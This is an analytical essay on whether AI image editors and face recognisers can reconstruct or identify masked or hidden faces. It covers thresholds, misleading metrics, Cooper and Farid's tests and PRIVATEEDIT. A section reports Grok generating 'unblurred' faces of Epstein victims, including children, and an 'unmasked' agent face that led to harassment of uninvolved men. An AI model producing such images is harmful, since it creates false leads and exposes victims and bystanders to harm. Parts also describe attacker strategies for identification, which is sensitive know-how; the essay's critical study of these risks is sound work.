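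With good photographs, a threshold may reject wrong matches without losing any correct ones. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 images, and the right person ranked first every time. Any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale kept all of those correct matches and returned nobody in searches for people who were not in the gallery.

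When pictures are poor, requiring matches to score above a strict threshold sharply reduces correct identifications. Kim and colleagues searched surveillance footage with other surveillance footage, and the best-trained version of AdaFace ranked the right person first in 35.05% of searches. With a threshold strict enough that only 1% of searches for absent people returned anyone, it found the right person in 4.96%. Even with mugshots, Grother and colleagues saw thousands of cases in which the right person ranked first but scored too low to pass the threshold. A reconstructed face is closer to surveillance footage than to a studio portrait in how much it reveals about the person, so rank-1 accuracy alone can make an attack look far more useful than it would be to someone searching for a stranger.

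In a closed-set test, everyone the tester searches for is in the gallery. This is the situation of an employer who wants to know which of 200 staff members is in a photograph of a protest, provided the person is certainly one of them. The reconstruction that scored 0.40 would come 35th among ten million people but almost certainly first among 200, because the chance that any of the other 199 scores higher is less than 1 in 1,000. A report of a closed-set result should therefore include the gallery size and the accuracy of a blind guess, which is 0.5% for 200 people.

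Errors in the gallery hurt search much more than verification. In a test with a million extra faces, Deng and colleagues' network initially ranked the right person first in only 81.03% of searches, although it verified 96.98% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. After they corrected wrong labels in the test data, search accuracy rose to 98.35% and verification to 98.48%.

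### Ways the score can mislead

The simplest way to test a reconstruction is to hide half of a photograph, have a model complete it, and compare the result with the original. The score may be too high because the two pictures also share pose, lighting and surroundings. Cooper and Farid raise this caveat about their own test on half-deleted faces. Their average score of 0.71 for the same person came from photographs taken on different occasions, so a completed face that scored 0.71 against its original would be weaker evidence that the two show the same person.

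Guo and colleagues trained a network to recognise altered faces. They noted that if it learned only to reproduce the embedding of the original of each altered photograph, it might pick up pose, lighting and expression instead of identity, so they trained it on two photographs of each person. The equivalent remedy for a test is to score the reconstruction against a different photograph of the same person, as Cooper and Farid did with masked and unmasked pictures of US senators.

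Two tools with the same average similarity score can expose very different shares of people. Suppose both tools' reconstructions average 0.40, but the standard deviation is 0.05 for the first and 0.15 for the second. At the threshold of 0.52 for a gallery of ten million, the first exposes about 1 person in 120 and the second about 1 in 5. Anyone who relies on a mask needs to know that share, and preferably who falls into it.

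A single attempt per face can make a method look better or worse than it is. When Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT complete the same senator's face 100 times, the scores ran from 0.29 to 0.54, so whether a picture passed the 0.42 threshold depended on chance. An attacker who has a suspect's photograph could make many pictures and keep only the one with the highest score, which also raises the risk of accusing the wrong person. With 100 attempts, a threshold set for one false match in a million may produce as many as 1 in 10,000. A test should therefore report the spread of scores over many attempts and, for an attacker with a suspect, also keep the highest of 100 scores for photographs of other people.

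A low score may also mean only that the recogniser failed to identify the face. Some privacy tools make small changes that disrupt standard networks but leave enough information for a network trained on such changes to identify the person. Guo and colleagues retrained a copy of ArcFace on altered faces, and it ranked another photograph of the same person first in 48.4% to 89.6% of searches when only one side of the comparison was altered. A score from an unadapted network is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could learn.

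Unfamiliar kinds of pictures can also raise scores. Grother shows that a face only 32 by 24 pixels can score high against a different person, and that false matches become more common as the head turns away from the camera. Algorithms work reliably only within a certain range of picture quality, and a threshold derived from ordinary photographs may not hold outside it. A partly generated face may also fall outside that range. Cooper and Farid derived their false match rates from pairs of real photographs, so the rate for AI-completed faces could be different. Scoring each completed face against photographs of other people would show whether it is.

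The choice of network can distort comparisons between studies. A score of 0.45 from ArcFace isn't equivalent to 0.45 from AdaFace, and even two versions of ArcFace trained on different photographs can have different scales. Studies are comparable when they report non-match rates at the same false match rate, with a separate threshold for each network. Results also depend on which photographs are compared. Deng and colleagues found that differences in age and pose widen the angle between photographs of the same person, so the threshold that best separates people in one collection is wrong for another. Their network's accuracy fell from 99.82% on Labeled Faces in the Wild to 95.45% on a version with larger age gaps and 92.08% on one with larger differences in pose.

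The network used to check the match also has to be independent of the attack. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, rebuilt faces by repeatedly adjusting a picture to raise its score from a recogniser. They replaced one photograph in each same-person pair with the rebuilt face and measured how often a network sorted the pairs correctly. ArcFace, which had supplied the scores during the attack, sorted 99.78% correctly, almost as many as with real photographs. FaceNet, a separate network, sorted 92.23% correctly, against 99.18% with real photographs. The difference between the networks was wider on a collection with large age gaps, at 98.10% for ArcFace and 82.00% for FaceNet.

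With further adjustment, the ArcFace score kept rising, while the FaceNet score levelled off and then sometimes fell. The later changes evidently exploited quirks of ArcFace and no longer made the face more like the person. Even the FaceNet figure is generous, because Razzhigaev and colleagues used the threshold that classified the most pairs correctly, which is a much easier test than requiring a false match rate of one in a million.

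### Scores that measure the picture

Papers on image editing often report other metrics that are easy to mistake for evidence about identity. Guo and colleagues cite research suggesting that traditional reconstruction metrics don't capture what people perceive as a loss of privacy. Each of the four most common metrics fails to capture it for a specific reason.

Face-FID measures how realistic a set of generated faces is as a whole. A network summarises each picture as a list of numbers, and the score compares the average and spread of these lists with those for a set of real faces. It doesn't compare a generated face with the person it is supposed to show, so swapping the results for Anna and Berta, the two women from the earlier example, wouldn't change the score.

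The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits a text, using a model trained on images and their captions. A picture of any smiling woman in a red coat can score well for "a smiling woman in a red coat", whether or not she is the person in the original photo.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, does compare a result with its own original, but pixel by pixel. It is based on the mean squared error (MSE):

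PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is calculated from squared pixel error and is meant to be higher for better reconstructions, can score a partly changed face above an unchanged one. Making every pixel of a portrait 20 levels brighter leaves the face the same, but the squared error is 400 and PSNR is about 22 decibels. If the brightness is left alone and a stranger's mouth and chin replace a tenth of the picture, with an average squared error of 1,000 there, the error over the whole picture is only 100 and PSNR is about 28 decibels. PSNR also favours a blurry average over a sharp guess.

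SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two pictures for brightness, contrast and pattern. It is less sensitive to changes in brightness than PSNR, but the windows have to line up. A slight turn of the head moves the eyes and mouth into different windows and lowers the score, even between two real photographs of one person. A new portrait of the right person in another pose, which Guo and colleagues would count as a successful attack, could therefore score worse on SSIM than the original photograph with a stranger's mouth.

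## What happens when commercial image editors are asked to show a half-hidden face?

On 7 January 2026, a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, in Minneapolis. X users had Grok "unmask" him, and within hours of the shooting, pictures that seemed to show him without his mask were spreading on social media. One Facebook post asked readers to help identify him and call the police. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) traced the pictures to a bystander's video in which the agent's face stays covered.

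The name Steve Grove spread with the pictures. NPR reported that its origin was unclear, but by the next day two men who had nothing to do with the shooting faced a wave of anger. One was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The other, Steven Grove, owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota. Tuquero noted that he resembled the man in the generated pictures. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and rejected his appeal. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1334* (2026) records alleged harassment and reputational harm to at least two uninvolved men.

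The generated face did not match the real agent, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo* (2026). The newspaper was one of several news organisations that had identified him by then. A federal court filing was a better clue than the picture. Vice President JD Vance said publicly that a car had dragged the agent in June, and his details matched the filing, which named an officer.

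### The Epstein photographs

About three weeks later, the US Justice Department published more than three million pages of files on Jeffrey Epstein, and X users began asking Grok to remove the black boxes that hid his victims' faces. One such post had more than 17.6 million views, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026).

Between 30 January and 5 February, the investigative collective Bellingcat found 31 requests on X for Grok to unblur photos from the Epstein files. Grok produced an image in response to 27 of them. The requests covered at least 20 photographs, many of them of children and young women. Bellingcat published its findings on 10 February as "Epstein Files: X Users Are Asking Grok to 'Unblur' Photos of Children", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1511* (2026). Landymore's *Creeps Are Using Grok to Unblur Children's Faces in the Epstein Files* reports that Bellingcat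 found some of the invented faces believable and others "comically bad".

The other four requests failed for several reasons, including privacy. Giancarlo Fiorella, Bellingcat's director of research, described the responses in CP24's *AI tool on X creating fake images related to Epstein files* (2026). Grok seems to have ignored one request, refused one on legal and ethical grounds, and refused two because the users weren't paying subscribers.

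Bellingcat then contacted X, which didn't reply, but Grok's behaviour changed. It ignored 14 of the next 16 requests that Bellingcat found, Landymore writes, and answered others with completely different pictures. When a user complained, Grok replied that minors' identities were hidden in the files for privacy and that it couldn't uncover or identify them.

Grok was "making a guess, based on other clues in the image", Fiorella told CP24, although that reply makes it sound as if Grok could have revealed the faces if its rules had allowed it. DW points out that invented faces create false leads and may hurt the victims further.

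These cases show that people will act on a generated face, but not how often such a face resembles the hidden one. The Minneapolis case allows one comparison, but the Epstein photographs allow none because the victims' real faces are rightly unavailable. Measuring the resemblance requires a test with known faces.

### Four hundred faces cut in half

The Minneapolis misidentification prompted Cooper and Farid to run such a test. They started with photographs of 400 people, half women and half men, divided equally among faces earlier researchers had judged to be Black, Caucasian, East Asian or South Asian. The eyes were at the same position in every picture, so a program could remove everything below the bridge of the nose.

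The researchers gave the upper halves of the faces to OpenAI's ChatGPT (gpt-image-1.5), Google's Gemini (gemini-2.5-flash-image) and Grok, with a short request for the full face. Grok had no API for editing images, so they used its website and tested it on only 80 of the 400 faces.

In the second part of the test, Cooper and Farid collected news photographs of 91 members of the 2019–2021 US Senate wearing face masks and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to show what was underneath. They then compared each result with the senator's official portrait. They left out Grok, again because it had no API.

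The table gives the average ArcFace scores, with standard deviations in brackets. For comparison, two real photographs of the same person averaged 0.71, and photographs of two different people averaged 0.04.

| Editor | Faces with the lower half cut away | Senators in worn masks |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.34 (0.10) | 0.41 (0.16) |
| Gemini | 0.52 (0.10) | 0.37 (0.09) |
| Grok | 0.51 (0.10) | not tested |

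Every average lies between the score for strangers and the score for the same person. Cooper and Farid measure the shortfall from the same-person score with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread around them. For cut faces, the gap to real same-person pairs was 2.1 for Gemini, 2.3 for Grok and 4.1 for ChatGPT, all well above the 0.8 that researchers often call a large difference. The second recogniser, AdaFace, gave similar figures of 1.8, 2.1 and 3.8.

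The same calculation against strangers also gives large gaps, about 3.3 for ChatGPT and 5.3 for Gemini. If the scores follow a bell curve, more than four-fifths of Gemini's completed faces and about one-fifth of ChatGPT's would pass the one-in-a-million threshold of 0.42.

The shared pose, lighting and surroundings may inflate the scores for cut faces, but they also mean that a perfect reconstruction would score 1, not 0.71. The editors therefore fall further short than the comparison with real pairs suggests.

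An editor can also score lower because it redraws the visible eyes and changes who the person appears to be. This *identity drift* happens even when an editor sees the whole face. Cooper and Farid didn't run complete faces through the editors, so their scores combine errors in guessing the chin with errors in copying the eyes. Copying errors might partly explain ChatGPT's low score on cut faces.

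### The senators

The senators are a better test of what happens to people who wear masks, because the compared photographs come from different occasions. Gemini's average fell from 0.52 on cut faces to 0.37 on senators, as expected if the shared photograph had inflated the first figure. ChatGPT's rose from 0.34 to 0.41. This may be because a mask shows something of the nose and jaw, or because the senators' faces appeared many times in the training data, but the test can't separate these explanations.

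Cooper and Farid then pooled the results from both editors and measured the non-match rate at increasingly strict thresholds. The other columns give the faces that did match.

| False match rate | Non-match rate, ArcFace | Still matched, ArcFace | Non-match rate, AdaFace | Still matched, AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 91.9% | 6.3% | 93.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
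| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | 71.4% | 23.1% | 76.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40.7% | 59.3% | 33.8% | 66.2% |
| 1 in a million | 52.3% | 47.7% | 44.5% | 55.5% |

Real pairs of photographs of the same person almost never failed at any of these thresholds. But those photographs were sharp and frontal and showed uncovered faces, while the photographs of masked senators came from news coverage, where people turn their heads and stand in poor light. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the photographs rather than the editors' guesses. Scoring unmasked news photographs of the same senators would have shown how many.

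The figures also have a fairly wide margin of error. If each editor returned one picture per senator, the pool contained 182 pictures, so the true non-match rate at the strictest threshold could be from about 45% to 60%. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than that because two pictures of the same senator aren't independent.

Pooling the editors' results also hides a probable difference between them. ChatGPT's scores are much more spread out than Gemini's, so it should produce more faces that pass the strictest threshold and more that fail the loosest.

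### A bad way to find a name and a weak place to hide

Cooper and Farid conclude that AI unmasking "is not suitable for biometric identification", and their table supports this conclusion for identifying a stranger. In a search of ten million faces, a threshold loose enough to match the right person about 92% of the time also matches about 100,000 strangers. The strictest threshold misses the right person more than half the time.

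Even at the strictest threshold in the table, about half of the completed faces matched the right portrait. An employer trying to identify a masked person among 200 staff members doesn't need a threshold that strict. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, more than four-fifths of the senators' faces matched, and a search of 200 people would produce about 0.2 false matches on average. These figures assume that generated faces produce false matches at the same rate as real ones.

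Both readings are right because they concern different attackers. A tool that fails too often to be useful as evidence can still have a roughly even chance of exposing a masked person.

### One senator, a hundred times

In Cooper and Farid's test, ChatGPT's 100 pictures of one senator scored from 0.29 to 0.54, with an average of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Gemini's scored from 0.21 to 0.36, with an average of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.04. About half of ChatGPT's pictures would pass the one-in-a-million threshold of 0.42, but none of Gemini's would.

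ChatGPT's best attempt would have passed the 0.52 threshold suited to a search of ten million people, while its worst equaled the 1 in 1,000 threshold of 0.29. Cooper and Farid take this variability as a further reason not to trust the tools.

Chance explains only part of the variation between senators, however. ChatGPT's standard deviation was 0.16 across all the senators but 0.05 across repeated pictures of one. Independent sources of variation add up as squares, so if that senator was typical, chance accounts for about a tenth of the variation:

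0.05² / 0.16² ≈ 0.10

For Gemini, the share is about a fifth. The rest comes from factors specific to the person and the photograph, such as how much of the face the mask covers, how sharp the eyes are, and perhaps how famous the senator is.

The pooled figure of about half therefore probably averages over some senators who match on nearly every attempt and others who hardly ever do. People deciding whether to rely on a mask would need to know which group they belong to, and they can't learn that from the published averages. This estimate is also based on only one senator, and repeating the exercise for all 91 would make it more reliable.

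No one appears to have published a repeat of Cooper and Farid's test with newer editors, although OpenAI and Google have both released several since. Cooper and Farid accept that better models may draw hidden features more accurately. A newer editor might also copy the visible half more faithfully, which would raise its score even if it drew the chin no more accurately.

### Did the editor earn the match, or did the eyes?

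A masked photograph already shows the eyes, the brows and usually the forehead, which a recogniser could compare with the portrait without any editing. Cooper and Farid report no score for the masked photograph alone, or for the upper half of a cut face, so their results can't show how much the editors contributed.

If the masked photographs had averaged an ArcFace score of 0.30 against the senators' portraits, ChatGPT would have raised the score by about 0.11 and would be part of the threat. If they had averaged 0.45, both editors would have made the senators harder to recognise. The published table is compatible with either result. Todt and colleagues' definition of a successful attack requires comparing the scores of the masked and edited photographs.

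Older work on face completion did make the comparison, but with networks trained for the task instead of commercial editors. Yang (2024), in *Face Mask Removal with Region-attentive Face Inpainting*, used software to paste surgical masks, cloth masks, N95-type masks and scarves onto a large collection of celebrity photographs. Yang used 158,003 of the pictures to train one network to find the mask and another to fill in the covered region. Yang then tested how well two recognisers, ArcFace and the smaller MobileFaceNet, identified people from the original, masked and completed versions.

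| Picture | ArcFace accuracy | MobileFaceNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original face | 76.44% | 77.61% |
| Masked face, completed by Yang's network | 73.87% | 75.67% |
| Masked face, left as it was | 70.04% | 68.31% |

Pasting on a mask lowered ArcFace's accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, to 70%, and generating a mouth and chin raised it by 3.8 points, to 74%. MobileFaceNet lost 9.3 points with the mask and regained 7.4 with completion. Both recognisers already had most of their accuracy with the mask on. If commercial editors behave similarly, most of the matches in Cooper and Farid's table were due to the eyes.

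Yang attributes the gain to better detail and a closer likeness to the real face, but Yang's comparison with four earlier completion networks makes this doubtful. RFR, one of the four, scored second worst on PSNR and SSIM, which measure closeness to the original picture, yet ArcFace did almost as well on its faces (73.71%) as on Yang's. RN, another, scored worst on both measures, but its faces gave the second-best result with MobileFaceNet.

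If a closer likeness were the reason, these rankings should roughly agree. They fit better with what Li and colleagues' results suggest, that almost any plausible mouth helps a recogniser trained on whole faces.

A harder version of the task starts from the eyes alone. *E2F-Net* (Hassanpour, Jamalbafrani and colleagues, 2024) hid about three-quarters of each picture and generated the hidden part, including the hair. It first retrained ArcFace to tell people apart by the area around the eyes, using 5.6 million pictures cropped to that area. A second network extracted features such as pose, expression and skin colour. The system combined the outputs of both networks and passed them to StyleGAN, an existing generator of realistic faces. It then adjusted the result until the area around the eyes resembled the input.

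The retrained recogniser's accuracy is evidence of how much the eyes reveal about identity. Given only the eyes, it correctly determined 95.6% of the time whether two pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild showed the same person. Its accuracy was 88.28% on a collection with large age gaps and 68.91% on one that compares frontal with profile views. Guessing would give 50% in each case.

Hassanpour and colleagues then compared recognition with and without completion on 960 pairs of celebrity photographs, half of which showed the same person. Accuracy was 90.81% from the eye area alone and 96.04% after their system had completed one face in each pair. They suggest that the system preserves the identity information around the eyes and predicts related information about the rest of the face.

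The comparison can't establish this, because the two tests differed in more than the completion. The test on eyes used the retrained recogniser and cropped both pictures in each pair. The test on completed faces used an ordinary whole-face recogniser, and the second picture in each pair was a real photograph of the whole face. Any of these changes could have raised the accuracy. A fair test would have kept the second picture whole in both cases and used the best available recogniser for each input.

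The system also made errors in features that are hard to infer from the eyes. It sometimes generated hair in a different colour from the eyebrows, and Hassanpour and colleagues note that the eye area doesn't reliably show whether a man has a beard. An investigator would probably give both hair colour and facial hair a lot of weight in a generated portrait.

### Recognising people without removing the mask

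Software can also compare a masked face with a photograph without generating an image. NIST tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) digitally added masks to photographs of travellers entering the United States and compared them with the same people's immigration application photographs. They ran 152 algorithms on 6.2 million images.

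Each algorithm used a threshold that let it wrongly match no more than 1 in 100,000 pairs of different people. Without masks, the most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of travellers. With the largest masks, which covered about 70% of the face, the most accurate algorithms failed to match about 5%.

At the same false match rate, ArcFace failed to match 40.7% of the senators' completed faces. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one for the travellers, because the algorithms were different and the travellers mostly faced the camera, while the senators often didn't. Still, the gap is so large that an attacker with good software and a photograph of the suspect would probably do better to match the masked face without completing it.

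Error rates on masked faces depend heavily on the software. In November 2020, Ngan and colleagues reported that some algorithms that failed on fewer than 1% of uncovered faces failed on 10% to 40% of masked ones. Some developers cut their error rates on masked faces by up to a factor of ten between the versions they submitted before the pandemic and those they submitted after it began. Software written since then is unlikely to be worse.

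Failures also increased the higher the mask sat on the face. For the median algorithm submitted during the pandemic, they rose about sixfold when the mask left the nose uncovered, twentyfold when it covered the nose in the usual way, and thirtyfold when it reached nearly to the eyes. Wide masks caused about 1.5 times as many failures as rounder N95-style ones. Many algorithms also did worse with black and red masks than with white and light blue ones, which Ngan and colleagues couldn't explain.

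One suggested design first checks both pictures for a mask. If either shows one, it compares only the area around the eyes, and otherwise it compares the full face. It doesn't guess what a hidden mouth or chin looks like, so an invented one can't mislead it.

When only one of the two pictures showed a mask, false matches changed little and in most cases became slightly rarer. When both people wore masks, most algorithms wrongly matched strangers 10 to 100 times as often at the same threshold. An investigator who uses ordinary software to compare masked faces from two protests is therefore much more likely to link two different people.

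The NIST test probably makes recognition look easier than it would be at a protest. The masks were digital, in plain colours and fitted to each face, and the travellers were cooperating with the camera. The test also only compared pairs of faces and did not search a gallery. Ngan and colleagues recommend that anyone using face recognition software measure its accuracy on their own pictures of people in real masks.

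## Can an image editor rebuild a face that has been removed completely?

The masked senators' eyes were visible, which may account for many of the matches. Tamboli and colleagues built PRIVATEEDIT for people who want an edited photo, such as a professional headshot, without giving their face to the company that runs the editor. It covers the eyes as well as the nose, cheeks and mouth. In their tests, the faces that the editor drew in the gap resembled the hidden ones very little on average, but the researchers never asked the editor to recover the hidden faces.

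### Covering the face and putting it back

The program runs MediaPipe FaceMesh, a small neural network that locates about 468 points on a face. It draws an outline around the inner face, like a rubber band stretched around the outermost points. It then enlarges the outline slightly, in case identifying features remain at the edge, and covers everything inside.

Tamboli and colleagues describe the covering in different ways. Their formula is a solid fill, and in the description accompanying their code they mention "a constant value or noise", but elsewhere in the paper they write that the program softly blends a "Canny-edge overlay" onto the region. Canny edge detection traces lines where a picture's brightness changes sharply. The difference could matter a great deal, because lines traced from the original face would show the shape of its eyes, nose and mouth, which a solid fill hides. Tamboli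 and colleagues don't say which picture the lines come from.

The device then sends the masked input and the user's instruction to the third-party model, which changes the clothes, background and lighting and fills the gap with an invented face. When the edited picture comes back, the program runs FaceMesh again and uses the points on the invented face to work out where the real one should go. It divides the real face into small pieces and shifts, stretches and turns each one to fit over the invented face. Finally, it applies Poisson blending, which Li and colleagues used to even out colour along the edge of a filled patch.

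These last steps need little computing power. On an M2 processor, aligning and blending a 512-by-512-pixel image took less than 25 milliseconds and used less than 15 MB of memory.

The method works only for pictures taken roughly from the front. If the editor turns the head, the program has no pixels for the side of the nose that the original picture doesn't show. Tamboli and colleagues suggest asking the editor for a front-facing version when this happens. The program also can't relight a face, so strong shadows in the new picture may not match those on the old face.

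### A hundred celebrity headshots

Tamboli and colleagues drew 100 photographs at random from the front-facing pictures in CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. They sent each to OpenAI's image service with the instruction "Make a professional headshot out of this picture". In one condition the service received the whole photograph, and in another it received the masked input. In the third, their program put the real face back into a headshot made from the masked input. The editor was probably older than the gpt-image-1.5 that Cooper and Farid tested, because Tamboli and colleagues name GPT-4o among the models they compared against and consulted OpenAI's documentation in June 2025.

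They then compared each result with the original photograph. The table gives the averages.

| Picture | Cosine similarity | Face-FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headshot from the whole face | 0.39 | 517 | 0.30 |
| Headshot from the masked input | 0.12 | 683 | 0.30 |
| Headshot from the masked input, with the real face put back | 0.77 | 227 | 0.29 |

The CLIP scores are almost identical because all three kinds of picture look like studio headshots, regardless of who is in them. Tamboli and colleagues conclude from the second row that "identity-masked inputs are not easily reconstructible by third-party models".

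### Why the whole face scored only 0.39

Even when the service received the complete face, its headshots scored only 0.39 against the original photographs. By comparison, pairs of real photographs of the same person, taken on different occasions, averaged 0.71 on ArcFace in Cooper and Farid's test. Tamboli and colleagues attribute the low score to identity drift, saying that the model adjusts the face to suit the instruction, for instance by making it more symmetrical or more "professional".

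Editors that redraw the whole picture can also lower the embedding score by introducing small errors in the face's proportions. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), a study of GPT-4o's image generation, found that the model redraws the entire picture even when the user marks a small area to change, and that it often fails to reproduce a picture exactly when no edit is needed.

A second measurement suggests that 0.39 was not unusual for OpenAI's models at the time. *UnicEdit-10M* (2025) introduced a large collection of edited pictures for training other models and compared it with GPT-Image-Edit-1.5M, an earlier collection made with OpenAI's tools. In the earlier collection, the average ArcFace similarity between original and edited portraits was only 0.30. In one pair, the woman's apparent ethnicity had changed. The new collection scored 0.89, so editing a portrait doesn't have to change the face this much.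 However, the comparison favours the researchers' own collection, and the two collections contain different edits.

Newer editors seem to drift less from the original face, at least when asked for a small change. Ilyosbekov (2026), in *Localize, Don't Beautify*, asked five commercial editors in November 2026 to preview a facelift or a nose operation on computer-generated faces. The median ArcFace score ranged from 0.76 for GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst to 0.86 for FLUX 3. Some of the loss is expected, because a new nose should lower the score a little. FLUX 3's score is inflated because it returned most of the facelift pictures almost unchanged. Although the prompts included instructions to keep the same person and not to smooth the skin, the editors still altered the forehead and the area around the eyes in many pictures. The test used only eight invented people and one output per condition, so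 the ranking of the editors is rough.

Drift can also affect some people more than others. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, put celebrity photographs through four edits in a row, such as a new hairstyle followed by a hat. They scored the results against other photographs of the same celebrity, which makes it harder for a shared pose or background to raise the score. Most of the six editors preserved more than 70% of a person's facial identity by this measure, but several preserved young faces better than old ones.

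Drift lowers the practical ceiling for this comparison from 1 to about 0.39, the score the same test would have given if the masking had failed completely and the service had received the whole face. If different people average 0.04 on the network Tamboli and colleagues used, as they do on Cooper and Farid's ArcFace, the score of 0.12 lies about 23% of the way from 0.04 to 0.39, but only 8% of the way from 0.04 to 1. Neither percentage measures how much of the face leaked, because cosine similarity doesn't measure information.

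The ceiling applies only to this editor and this instruction. In Cooper and Farid's test, Gemini scored 0.52 from only the upper half of each face, although the two studies may have used different networks. An attacker who wanted a good likeness would choose an editor that drifts less.

People also judged the drifted headshots much more favorably than the software did. Ten raters gave the headshots made from whole faces 4.72 out of 5 for preserving identity, and those with the real face put back 4.96. So a picture can score 0.39 and still look like the right person to most viewers. Tamboli and colleagues don't report ratings for the faces drawn from masked inputs, so it's unknown how convincing people would find those, which the software scored at 0.12.

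### What 0.77 and Face-FID add

The score of 0.77 measures how well the program restored the original face, and it is high mainly because most of the face is the original. *Envisage* (Agarwal and Bhrany, 2026) gives an extreme example from an earlier tool for previewing nose surgery, which generated a whole new face and then pasted the original pixels around the nose. Its pictures scored 0.509 with the copied pixels and 0.023 without them.

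The reason the score isn't higher than 0.77 is less obvious. The recogniser's input probably includes some hair, the edge of the jaw and the new lighting, all of which the editor can change. Stretching the real face to fit the points on an invented one may also alter its proportions slightly.

Tamboli and colleagues treat Face-FID as a measure of realism, where lower is better. By that measure, headshots with the real face put back (227) are far more realistic than those the service made from whole faces (517). But their raters scored the whole-face headshots higher for natural blending, at 4.88 out of 5 compared with 4.72.

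A better explanation is that Face-FID here mostly repeats the cosine similarity. It is meant for large sets of pictures, but Tamboli and colleagues also print a value under individual pictures. A single picture has no spread to compare, so the formula reduces to the squared distance between two embeddings. If both embeddings have the same length ℓ, that distance depends only on the cosine:

‖a − b‖² = 2ℓ² (1 − cos(a, b))

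Dividing each Face-FID value by 1 minus the matching cosine should then give the same number. With the more precise cosines in the paper's text (0.123, 0.389 and 0.766), the results are about 780 for the masked input, 850 for the whole face and 970 for the face put back. Modest differences in embedding length could explain the variation.

If Tamboli and colleagues instead computed Face-FID over all 100 pictures at once, the sample was too small. A hundred pictures can vary in at most 99 independent directions, and a face embedding often has 512 dimensions. Either way, the Face-FID values of 683, 517 and 227 add little evidence beyond the cosines.

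### What the "reconstruction" test asked for

Tamboli and colleagues describe the masked condition as simulating "an adversarial reconstruction attempt", but their published algorithm does not instruct the model to work out what the hidden person looked like. The program calls the service twice, labelling one call as reconstruction and the other as the ordinary edit. Both calls send the same masked picture with the same headshot instruction, and only the name of the saved file differs. The "reconstruction" is therefore another run of the ordinary edit, including the invented face that the program would normally cover up.

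By the data-processing inequality, a better instruction can't supply information about the person that the masked input lacks, but it can affect how well the model uses the information that is there. Asking for a professional headshot may lead the model to tidy the hair, change the lighting and draw a conventionally attractive face, and any of these changes could make the result look less like the person. Cooper and Farid asked their editors directly for the full face, which is closer to what an attacker would do. It is not known whether such a request would raise the score of 0.12.

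The test also doesn't match the attacker Tamboli and colleagues have in mind, an honest-but-curious company that knows how the masking works. Such a company has no need to draw a face. It could train a recogniser to compare the masked picture directly with photographs of its customers, or train its own reconstruction model, as the specialist attacker does. Tamboli and colleagues tested neither attack on identity. They did ask chatbots to guess traits such as eye color from masked pictures, but guessing traits is different from identifying the person.

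### How low is 0.12?

Tamboli and colleagues give no scores for pairs of different people and no threshold for a match. They also don't name the network that produced the embeddings, either in the paper or on the front page of their code repository. A score of 0.12 could therefore be typical for two strangers or well above that. They print individual scores for some example pictures but only averages for the full set of 100, so a reader can't tell whether most faces scored about 0.12 or most scored near zero and a few scored high.

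A worked example shows why the spread matters. It rests on four assumptions, and Tamboli and colleagues' data can't confirm any of them:

- The unnamed network uses the same scale as the ArcFace network in Cooper and Farid's study, where different people average 0.04 and the threshold for a 1% false match rate is 0.23.
- The scores of the 100 invented faces follow a bell curve around 0.12.
- Their standard deviation is 0.10. Cooper and Farid found this value for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on faces with the lower half cut away.
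- Invented faces produce false matches at the same rate as real photographs.

The average of 0.12 is well below the 1% threshold. But the threshold is only 1.1 standard deviations above that average:

(0.23 − 0.12) / 0.10 = 1.1

If the scores follow a bell curve, about one invented face in seven would match the right person at a threshold that one stranger in a hundred passes. At 0.42, the threshold that one stranger in a million passes, about one in 740 would match, because that threshold is three standard deviations above the average.

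The result depends heavily on the third assumption. About one face in 70 would pass the 1% threshold if the standard deviation were 0.05, but about one in four would if it were 0.16, as it is for ChatGPT's pictures of different senators.

Suppose someone compared each invented face with all 100 original photographs, and strangers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.08, as in Cooper and Farid's test. Under the same assumptions as before, the right photograph would come first for about one face in eight, compared with one in 100 by guessing. A search this inaccurate would be useless for finding a stranger among millions but might help someone with a short list of suspects.

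Checking this would need no new pictures. Comparing each invented face with the 99 other originals, using the same network, would give scores for 9,900 pairs of different people. Those scores would show what counts as low and provide a threshold. Ranking all 100 originals by their score against each invented face would show how often the right person came first.

Even a score clearly above the strangers' average wouldn't prove that the model recovered anything about the hidden features. Each invented face is scored against the photograph it was edited into, so the two may share a pose, hairline and skin tone. Cooper and Farid's strangers already matched in gender and race, so a model that only drew a face of the right general type might not score above 0.04, but pose and hair could still raise the score. Scoring the invented face against a second photograph of the same celebrity would remove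 much of this effect.

The published procedure also limits the attacker to one reconstruction of each masked input, whereas a real attacker can make many, and it gives the service no reference images of the hidden person. However, the service's training data may have included some of the celebrities, so a private person's face might score lower than 0.12 under the same test.

### What the design does achieve

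Tamboli and colleagues argue for PRIVATEEDIT on the grounds that people now have to choose between using a good editor and keeping their face private. They tried Stable Diffusion XL, which people can download instead of using an online service, but it often failed to follow the headshot instruction even when the whole face was visible. PRIVATEEDIT needs no access to the editor's inner workings, so people can use it with an unmodified commercial service.

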